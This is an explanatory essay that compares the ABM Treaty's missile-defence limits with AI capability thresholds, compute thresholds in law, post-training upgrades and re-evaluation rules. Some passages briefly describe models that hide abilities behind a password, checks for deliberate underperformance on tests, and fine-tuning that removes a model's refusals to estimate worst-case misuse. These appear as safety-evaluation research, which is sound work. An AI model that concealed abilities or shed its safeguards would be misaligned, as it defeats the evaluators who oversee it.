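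They also accused some critics of inconsistency. During the Cold War, defenders of the treaty had dismissed worries about Soviet air defences because no one had seen the Soviet Union test them against strategic missiles. Now some of the same people wanted to judge American systems by their untested potential. The charge was fair, but the American government had changed its position too. In 1990 it complained that the SA-10 and SA-12 might have ABM capabilities, and three years later it proposed a rule under which untested capabilities would not count.

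Supporters of the proposal also argued that no commander would rely on an untested defence. Wright replied that the United States had used the Patriot against Iraqi missiles with a range of about 600 km, although it had tested the system only against missiles with half that range. By the formula above, doubling the range from 300 to 600 km raises a missile's speed by about 40%, the same proportion as going from 5 to 7 km per second. The Patriot's poor record in that war suggests that such an increase can cause a defence serious trouble. But Wright was right that a government under attack will use what it has, and a rival planning its nuclear forces would have to allow for that.

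### The objection that the limits were too strict

Most congressional critics accepted the limit of 5 km per second but objected to everything the negotiators had added to it. In a defence law for 1996, Congress itself used that speed and the 3,500 km range to define the tests that would make a system subject to the treaty. The law also required the president to send any stricter agreement to the Senate.

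Representative Curt Weldon feared that the Pentagon would "dumb down" its theatre defences to avoid arguments with Russia. Even a statement that the United States had no plans for a faster interceptor might discourage officials from planning one. The worry was plausible, though the administration maintained that all six of its main theatre defence programmes could continue unchanged.

Writing for the Heritage Foundation, Spring (1998) argued more broadly in *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* that the United States was extending an outdated treaty to weapons it had never covered, just as more countries were acquiring missiles. The paper listed top speeds of 5.5 and 4.5 km per second among the new restrictions, but these figures came from the statements of plans, and the agreement itself did not limit an interceptor's speed. Spring's complaint that the second agreement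 failed to resolve the old ambiguity was better founded, since the agreement referred the hardest cases back to the wording that had caused the ambiguity.

Spring also opposed banning space-based interceptors, which might have been used against missiles like those Iraq fired in 1991. The administration answered that an orbiting interceptor could hit a strategic missile more easily than a theatre missile, because the strategic missile spends longer in space. If so, no test limit could have restricted such a weapon to theatre defence.

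Spring cited a 1995 Heritage Foundation study to show that data from outside sensors would let THAAD protect four times as much territory against a missile with a range of 3,000 km, and wanted the Navy's faster system to have the same data. Spring and Wright disagreed about policy, but the figure supports Wright's technical point that how much territory a defence can protect depends heavily on the network around it. Russia had tried to ban space-based tracking sensors for theatre defences, and the United States had refused.

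### Why the agreements never took effect

The two agreements could enter into force only together with a third, which named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. Many senators disliked the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements*, Senator Jon Kyl suggested that the treaty would become void if the Senate rejected the succession agreement. Sending the package to the Senate therefore put the treaty at risk as well as the speed limits.

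Clinton promised to submit the agreements once the Russian parliament had approved START II, a treaty to reduce strategic weapons. The parliament approved START II in April 2000, but Clinton never submitted the agreements. By then the administration was seeking larger changes to the ABM Treaty so that the United States could build a limited national missile defence.

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002. The line between theatre and strategic defence had little to do with the withdrawal, because a defence of the whole country would have broken Article I however carefully the two sides had defined a theatre interceptor.

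### A theatre interceptor against an ICBM target

On 16 November 2020, the American destroyer USS John Finn used an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor to destroy a mock ICBM north-east of Hawaii. Wasserbly (2020) reported that this was the interceptor's first test against a target of that class. According to the U.S. Navy (2020), the interceptor was originally designed to stop intermediate-range missiles.

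The 1997 agreements would have forbidden the test, because a realistic imitation of an ICBM would travel at over 6 km per second. Intermediate-range missiles were already an awkward case, since the term usually covers ranges of 3,000 to 5,500 km and the 1997 limit divided that class.

The interception supports the critics' argument that a missile built for theatre defence may have a real chance of hitting an ICBM before any test demonstrates this. It also fits what Wright and Spring had each written about sensors, because the ship fired after receiving tracking data from a wider network. It is weaker evidence that the interceptor would be reliable in war. The Navy described a developmental test against one target and called the result a step towards deciding whether the missile could help defend the United States. The test also does not establish how THAAD, a different system, would perform.

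American officials themselves had not been sure whether the interceptor could defeat an ICBM, and Congress had ordered them to find out by the end of 2020.

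## How are capability thresholds for AI written?

The 1997 missile-defence agreements set thresholds in kilometres per second. No such unit exists for a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, so AI companies describe their capability thresholds in words and then choose tests to judge whether a model has reached them. Legislators have mostly started from the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is easier to measure.

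### The company thresholds in December 2026

Three leading developers publish such thresholds: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April and was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

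In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was working on a new text of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was still applying version 2 (2025) when it classified a model called Astra on 1 September.

| Company | Areas with thresholds | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that might sabotage its users' work; automated research | Two for weapons, one for each other area |
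| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | High and Critical |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and loss of control | "Critical" levels for severe harm, and two lower "tracked" levels |

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so biological weapons allow the best comparison.

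### What ability, and in whose hands?

The next table gives the operative words for biological weapons. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, quotes OpenAI's definition in full.

| | Anthropic, known weapons | Anthropic, novel weapons | OpenAI, High | Google, critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | "significantly help" people make or obtain a weapon and use it | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
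| In whose hands | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | A "well-resourced team" | "novice" actors | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| Compared with | Not stated | The best AI models of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Harm | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | As bad as COVID-19, or worse | "known biological or chemical threats" | "expected harm at severe scale" |
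| Consequence | Keep or improve present safeguards | Extend them to more uses | Safeguards before release | Stronger security, and a safety case before release |

"Uplift" and "counterfactual assistance" both mean the improvement over what people could have done without the model.

The user a threshold specifies matters as much as the ability. A model that can guide a science student through a known method but is no use to a specialist trying to invent something would probably cross Anthropic's first threshold and OpenAI's, but not Anthropic's second. A model reaches that second threshold if a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading experts.

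Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, rather than with the previous model, reveals small improvements that add up. All three companies use a fixed baseline in at least one threshold, though Anthropic states one only for novel weapons.

However, these baselines are becoming harder to reproduce. To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group that works without the model. As Rijo points out, Google's Gemini models now answer questions in Google Search, so a volunteer using an ordinary search engine no longer shows what people can do without generative AI.

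The companies can also use a moving comparison when they decide what to do about a model that has crossed a threshold. Google may consider whether another public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, because one more release would then add little risk. Anthropic may argue similarly, but its board and an oversight trust must approve the decision if the argument plays a major part. If several companies reason like this, each can treat its own release as a small addition while the total risk keeps growing.

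Article VI of the ABM Treaty forbade giving air defences a certain capability, whereas AI companies expect their models to cross these thresholds and promise to take precautions when they do. Anthropic's precautions include programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. Google's include a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

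The companies also leave themselves room to do less than they recommend. Google recommends a level of security for each threshold but may accept a lower level if, for example, that level matches what other companies apply to similar models. Anthropic separates its own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

### Which words need judgement?

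When a threshold uses words such as "significantly", "meaningful", "serious" or "severe", someone has to decide how much is enough. Suppose 50 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model's help and 50 attempt it without. Eight succeed with the model (16%) and five without it (10%). A company could describe that as a rise of six percentage points or of 60%. With groups this small, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of seven points and a rise of 19. A larger study would narrow the range, but no calculation would show whether the effect was "meaningful".

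The word "meaningful" in OpenAI's threshold excludes trivial help. American officials read the same word into Article VI of the ABM Treaty, where it similarly excused trivial abilities. Under the treaty, though, the other government could dispute how much ability was meaningful.

Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the new tracked levels but objected that Google still relied on internal judgement with little external accountability.

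A precise-sounding word can also cause problems. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks concerns "automating" attacks or the discovery of exploitable flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reasonably objects that a model might greatly help human attackers before it automates anything.

A company can limit the damage from vague wording by deciding in advance what to do when it is unsure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, without waiting for a firm finding. In 1968, American analysts similarly could not "exclude" an ABM capability for the SA-5, but nobody had agreed what to do in that case.

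### From a threat to a test score

Companies can't safely test whether a model lets a novice make a biological weapon by having a novice try to make one, so they measure something less dangerous and infer the answer from the result.

Google first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then defines the threshold as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to lead to harm in those ways. Its staff design tests for those capabilities and set an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, because a model might improve before the next full assessment. The biological and nuclear part of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows this order, moving from the threats to the assessments and outside testing. It then considers whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately did badly, and finally reaches a conclusion.

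The hardest step is judging danger from test scores. Suppose a project has five stages, and a novice has an independent 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance at every stage to 80%, the overall chance becomes 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Now suppose the novice has only a 5% chance at one of the stages, and the model doesn't help with it. Raising the other four from 50% to 80% then raises the overall chance from 0.3% to 2%. Testers who examined only those four stages would get identical scores in both cases. To interpret the scores, they need weapons experts to tell them which stage holds people back, because the test doesn't show it.

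Scores also depend on elicitation. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as "best-of-N", in which a model makes several attempts and testers keep the best. If a model succeeds on 20% of single attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Which figure matters depends on whether a real user could try ten times and recognise the attempt that worked.

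One response is to give up fixed tests. Since 2024 Anthropic's policy has relied on an overall argument about a model's abilities, partly because tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. In the current edition, the company says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will be decisive. Testers can therefore adopt better methods as they appear, but outsiders cannot tell beforehand which result would put a model over the threshold. A Russian or American engineer, by contrast, could have said in advance that a missile target moving at 5.1 km per second would be over the limit.

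### Weights, tools or the finished product?

A capability threshold might apply to a model's trained weights, to the running model with its tools, or to the product with its safeguards. The tools affect what the model can do, and the safeguards affect what the public can do with it. The companies' wording refers sometimes to one of the three and sometimes to another.

OpenAI defines its Critical level for cyberattacks by what "a model" can do. One way for a model to reach this level is to find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them, all without human intervention. When the company concluded that Astra had reached this level, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that the model could do so "with the right tools and access". The label is applied to the model alone, although the ability also depends on the tools and access it is given.

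Google refers to "frontier AI models or systems" and tries to test for both. Its testers add scaffolding and extra computation to approximate the systems that other people are likely to build with the model. Their result is therefore partly a forecast, and someone may later build better scaffolding than they expected. Google also treats versions as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, although it has separate rules for when a new version needs more tests.

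The precautions also differ in what they protect. Security measures protect the weights, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards, while filters and account checks protect the product. Google may also skip the full assessment for a release to a small number of trusted testers, so the requirements for the same weights can depend on who will use them.

Weights are the easiest part of an AI system to identify and guard, like the missiles in the SA-5 air defence system. But a rule that covers only that part can miss an improvement elsewhere, such as a new tool for an AI model or a link to a distant radar for the SA-5.

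Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is broader still and covers the company's whole research effort. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as making two years' normal progress in one. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows ninefold. Over two normal years it grows 81-fold, so doubling the pace means achieving that 81-fold growth in one year, rather than twice the usual ninefold growth, which would be 18-fold.

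On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the finding on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, because the announcement was about where the research is heading and the earlier judgement was about a particular model.

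Google's nearest equivalent threshold covers a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with a substantial effect on the pace of progress. An acceleration that Google only expected would not count. In October, its report on Gemini 4 Argon found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic's wording lets it act on a forecast, so the two companies' findings, made a month apart, do not show that they disagree about the facts. The United States and Russia had a similar argument in the 1990s about whether to judge an interceptor by what it had done or what it could do.

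### Compute thresholds in law

Three laws begin with a compute threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for all three.

| Law | Training operations | What follows | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The developer must test the model, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | In force |
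| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Similar duties to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, a model that exceeds the compute threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. California counts the compute used for the original training run and for the developer's later fine-tuning and other modifications, and it imposes fuller duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature first passed a version that also depended on the cost of training, but the 2026 amendments brought the act close to California's.

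California's law uses compute to select developers and then requires the large ones to describe their own capability thresholds in words they choose. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices match the Californian and European requirements.

A compute threshold in these laws works much like the Foster box, the Pentagon's guidance on which missile tests needed a review. A model above the threshold gets closer attention. If the model is harmless, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing but can still release it.

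The best argument for compute is that a developer can work it out before training starts. For common types of model, the total is roughly:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU line. One with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over all three lines.

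The developer can check the figure against its equipment. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290. Nobody has to decide what "meaningful" means, and poor test results cannot lower the count. The threshold also spares most small companies, because so much computation is expensive.

Training compute is only a loose measure of a model's ability, which is the weakness of these thresholds. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, then three years after a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations, developers could train an equally able one with 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below every threshold in the table. Better tools and more computation during use can also increase a model's ability without adding to its training total. Conversely, a developer might use 10²⁶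 operations to train a poorly designed model that can do little harm.

The ABM Treaty's limit on radar potential had the same attraction, since either side could calculate a radar's potential from its power and antenna area. Physics fixes how that potential relates to the radar's ability to search the sky, so the limit kept its meaning as engineering improved. But the relation between compute and ability changes whenever researchers find a better way to train a model. This is why the European Commission can amend its figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the state's definitions need to change.

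## How much can a model improve without being trained from scratch?

Developers can improve a finished model a good deal while adding little to the total that a compute threshold counts. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of California's threshold, and then uses another 1% for fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning improves the model's programming as much as training it with five times the compute would have, the model programs like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would be well over the threshold. But the company's total is only 5.05 × 10²⁵.

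*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways of improving a model after its original training, including giving it tools, wording its instructions better, adding scaffolding, choosing among several answers and fine-tuning it on better data. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original compute. The survey put the compute for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at about $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000, which many more organisations can afford.

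### Measuring an upgrade in training compute

Ten extra points on a maths test may be harder to gain than ten on a programming test, so Davidson and colleagues converted improvements to a common scale. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from an upgrade. If an upgraded model trained with compute C reaches a certain score, and a model without the upgrade would need compute C′ to reach it, then:

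compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is a verifier, a model that picks the best of many attempted solutions to a maths problem. Training a verifier on people's judgements of every step, rather than on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by about 8 percentage points. Using 200 times as much training compute had raised it by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. Training the verifier took only about 0.001% of the original compute, but that figure excludes the work of the people who labelled 800,000 steps of reasoning.

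Such estimates are rough. This one rests on two scores, and Davidson and colleagues took all their data from papers whose authors had reason to choose tests that suited their techniques. The gain also depends heavily on the task. A small model called Toolformer was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then did better on maths and factual questions than a model trained with 20 times as much compute, but it hardly improved at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

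A very large figure may mean only that extra compute barely improves performance on that task. The measure is meaningless for tasks that a model cannot attempt without scaffolding, such as playing a video game.

### Training a finished model further

Fine-tuning trains a model further so that it becomes more likely to give the answers in a set of examples. The model already learned language and many facts in its original training, so it may need few examples to do much better at a particular task. In one case from the 2023 survey, researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on scientific papers with the formulas preserved. It then beat a model of the same family with 540 billion weights on the hardest maths tests, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 67. On easier tests, the gain was about 5.

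In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the algorithm makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This does not require example solutions. Models trained this way tend to write out long chains of reasoning, check them and go back when something fails.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known model of this kind. According to the research group Epoch AI, it scored 77% on a set of PhD-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, its likely starting point. The additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1.

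Some of that gain came from o1 thinking for longer rather than from the training. For a similar pair of Claude models, Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain to longer thinking and half to training. If the total gain is tenfold, that means a factor of about 3.2 from each. The companies have not said exactly how they built the models, so these figures assume that Epoch AI has paired them correctly. The gains were largest in maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. There was essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests, including one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken.

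The original training still limits what later training can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used scores from about 7,000 model versions to estimate, for each amount of original compute, the score that only the best 2% exceeded. For models originally trained with 10²⁴ operations, this practical ceiling was 83% for following instructions and 54% for difficult maths. On four of six tests the ceiling hardly changed as newer models appeared, but in maths it kept rising.

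Before any post-training, models were already near the ceiling on a test of broad knowledge but far below it in maths. For models with 13 billion weights, the estimated ceiling rose over the whole period from 3% to 94% in maths and from 15% to 52% on the knowledge test. Post-training may not explain all of these gains, because newer models of the same size may also have had more original training. Still, the contrast suggests that an upgrade can add reasoning more easily than knowledge. That is only partly reassuring for a threshold on dangerous knowledge, since a search tool can supply facts that the weights lack.

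### Tools, scaffolding and several copies

Tools help with things a model does badly, such as exact arithmetic. Scaffolding can also run several copies of a model. One copy might split a job among the others, or every copy might attempt the whole job and the scaffolding would take the most common answer.

Voting helps when the copies make different mistakes. If three copies each have an independent 70% chance of being right, at least two of them will be right 78% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, voting adds nothing.

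Better elicitation, including scaffolding, can greatly improve a model's performance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62% with much more.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, in which three models attempted the same 15 customer-service tasks under four scaffolds. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67%, a difference of four tasks. However, another model's score changed by two tasks when the researchers ran it twice with the same scaffold, so chance may explain a good part of GPT-4o's range.

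An average score can also hide the effect of a new scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold may change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. On a scale where 1 means different scaffolds rank models consistently, results ranged from 0.15 on one web-browsing test to 0.85 on another test. This matters for capability thresholds because a model might get better at one dangerous task and worse at several harmless ones while its average stays the same.

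### More computation for each answer

Users can let a model work longer on a problem, as measured by the number of tokens it reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this helps. For the study, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same simple scaffold and five attempts at each task. Within an attempt, the models could submit many answers and summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up.

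| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

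The small gains on the two computing tests are unsurprising, because their usual budgets were already large and the researchers raised them much less. The medical result is more informative, because a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The maths figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems.

Part of the improvement came from letting models try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they were not. Someone writing software can often get this kind of feedback by running the program. The scoring was generous even without feedback, because a task counted as solved if any of the answers was right.

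Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. In a related set of hacking exercises, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. A test with a fixed, modest budget may therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, making an upgrade look smaller than it is.

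### Do the gains add up?

If compute-equivalent gains simply multiplied, three upgrades worth a factor of nine each would together be worth a factor of 729. Davidson and colleagues suspected that real combinations achieve much less, although few studies had measured upgrades both separately and together. They did find results for AlphaCode, a programming system whose developers added six improvements one after another. The share of problems solved by one version went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. The fourth and fifth improvements account for nearly all the gain, and three of the others slightly lowered the score.

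Upgrades may overlap because they work in the same way. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), ranking the scaffolds by their scores on a set of interactive puzzles gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much computation they used. A tester who added the benefits of scaffolding and longer thinking together could be counting one improvement twice. The extra computation might also be a result of the higher scores, since a model that reaches more levels has more work to do.

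Training can give a model some of the benefit of scaffolding. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned to imitate other models that had scaffolding. Models the same size as the ones they imitated never fully matched them, but larger models, or ones allowed to reason for longer, narrowed or closed the gap.

Gains also shrink when a model has few mistakes left to correct. In the 72 runs of *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. The scaffolds helped a great deal at first but less as the weaker models improved, and they could even disrupt correct answers. In the British results, however, newer models gained more from a larger budget on harder tasks, because more of the problems had become solvable. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a fixed percentage allowance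 for future upgrades will hold for every ability or every generation of models.

### Does an upgrade reveal an ability or create one?

A model that does better after an upgrade may have gained a new ability or may have had it all along. American analysts had similar difficulty separating what the SA-5 could already do from what later changes might add.

How easily someone else could make the same improvement to a model depends partly on whether it brings out a latent ability or teaches a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a person with little data and compute may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. Before the upgrade, test scores can be the same whether the ability is latent or absent.

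They propose to tell them apart by measuring how much a model absorbs from its training examples:

excess description length = total error on each example just before learning from it − (number of examples × average error of the finished model on new examples)

Error here is measured in bits, the amount of information needed to correct the model's prediction. Suppose a model starts with an error of 5 bits per example and ends with 1. If the error drops after 10 examples, the model has absorbed about 40 bits, which suggests that the ability was mostly there already. If the drop takes 10,000 examples, it has absorbed about 40,000 bits, and the training probably taught the model something.

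Some abilities seem to take very little to bring out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the improvement available from fine-tuning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that just fixing the first two tokens of an answer from a base model, one with no post-training, could bring its reasoning close to the level of a version trained with reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that for one family of models, an opening such as "Alright" has much of this effect.

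Another test is to give the base model many tries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each, the base model solved all 29 at least once. The training had apparently made good answers more frequent rather than possible for the first time.

But reinforcement learning probably creates some abilities too. In the same work, a much longer training run raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the researchers considered a modest but real gain in reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal patterns linked to reasoning that appeared only later in training.

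*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning may not extend a model's abilities beyond their existing range. If the model never solves a problem, there is no successful attempt to reinforce. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this problem.

The evidence favours the view that reasoning training reveals abilities a model already has rather than teaching new ones, at least for short training runs on small models. It is a weaker guide to the largest models, because the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The distinction can also matter less in practice than in theory. A model that succeeds once in 64 tries is of little use to someone who cannot tell which try succeeded, so training that makes it succeed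 every time can be an important upgrade even if it teaches nothing new.

Developers cannot count on finding every latent ability before release. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes drawn new abilities out of models long after release. To test elicitation methods, the researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, so they knew what a good method should find.

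### Testing a model that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests, add filters or withdraw the model if a later upgrade proves dangerous. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, because people can then copy them, remove the safeguards and apply any training method or scaffold invented later. The Soviet Union could answer the complaint about its SA-5 radar by ending the activity because it controlled the radar, but no one controls every copy of a published model.

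OpenAI tried to allow for such improvement before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's staff trained the model for harmful use. They imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers and millions of dollars for compute but could not build such a model from scratch.

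The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests. It almost never refused afterwards and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises with a browser and a computer terminal. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, whose weights were not public, and three Chinese open-weight models.

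The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved, remained below o3 and completed none of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from poor use of time and tools rather than a lack of security knowledge, and other elicitation methods added no more than four points.

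OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached High either, and the company released the unaltered version.

This test was much more demanding than checking whether the released model refuses bad requests. But it was still a forecast of what other people would manage, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had used simple scaffolds and limited training data. The comparison with rival models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI had not given the rivals the same harmful training.

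OpenAI gave extra weight to that comparison because it could do little after the release. But Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring public models to the High or Critical level without any obvious jump. They advised developers to judge a model's absolute level of risk as well.

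## When must an upgraded model be tested again?

Full tests of an advanced model take too long to repeat after every change. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish a round of tests in about a month, and a developer may alter a model several times in that period. Companies and legislators therefore need a re-evaluation trigger, which is a rule for how much change or elapsed time requires a new test. They also have to choose a baseline to measure the change against.

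The leading companies at first used numerical measures of growth to decide when to test a model again. By December 2026 they had dropped these measures and relied mainly on their staff to judge whether a model had become significantly more capable.

### The first triggers

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months. Effective compute rises with better algorithms as well as with more training compute. The three-month tests were meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

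OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which followed in December 2023, set a stricter rule than Anthropic's. It called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a "major algorithmic breakthrough". If effective compute grows 16-fold during a training run, Anthropic's rule leads to two tests and OpenAI's to about four.

In the first edition of Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three companies thus used multiples of two, four and six for much the same purpose. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained why it had chosen its figure.

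Other developers took up the idea of a testing schedule. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists nine companies whose policies cover how often to test.

### What replaced the numbers

Anthropic changed its time limit first. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the short deadline had led to rushed elicitation. Staff had been putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and had too little time to improve their methods.

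A late test with good elicitation may well be more useful than an on-time test without it. But the longer interval also doubled the time in which a model could improve without a full test.

The 2025 version of the policy had two stages. Staff first ran a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if its results on automated tests had improved at least as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them, or if six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic based the second condition on time because it had no good way to measure those improvements. The official in charge of the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

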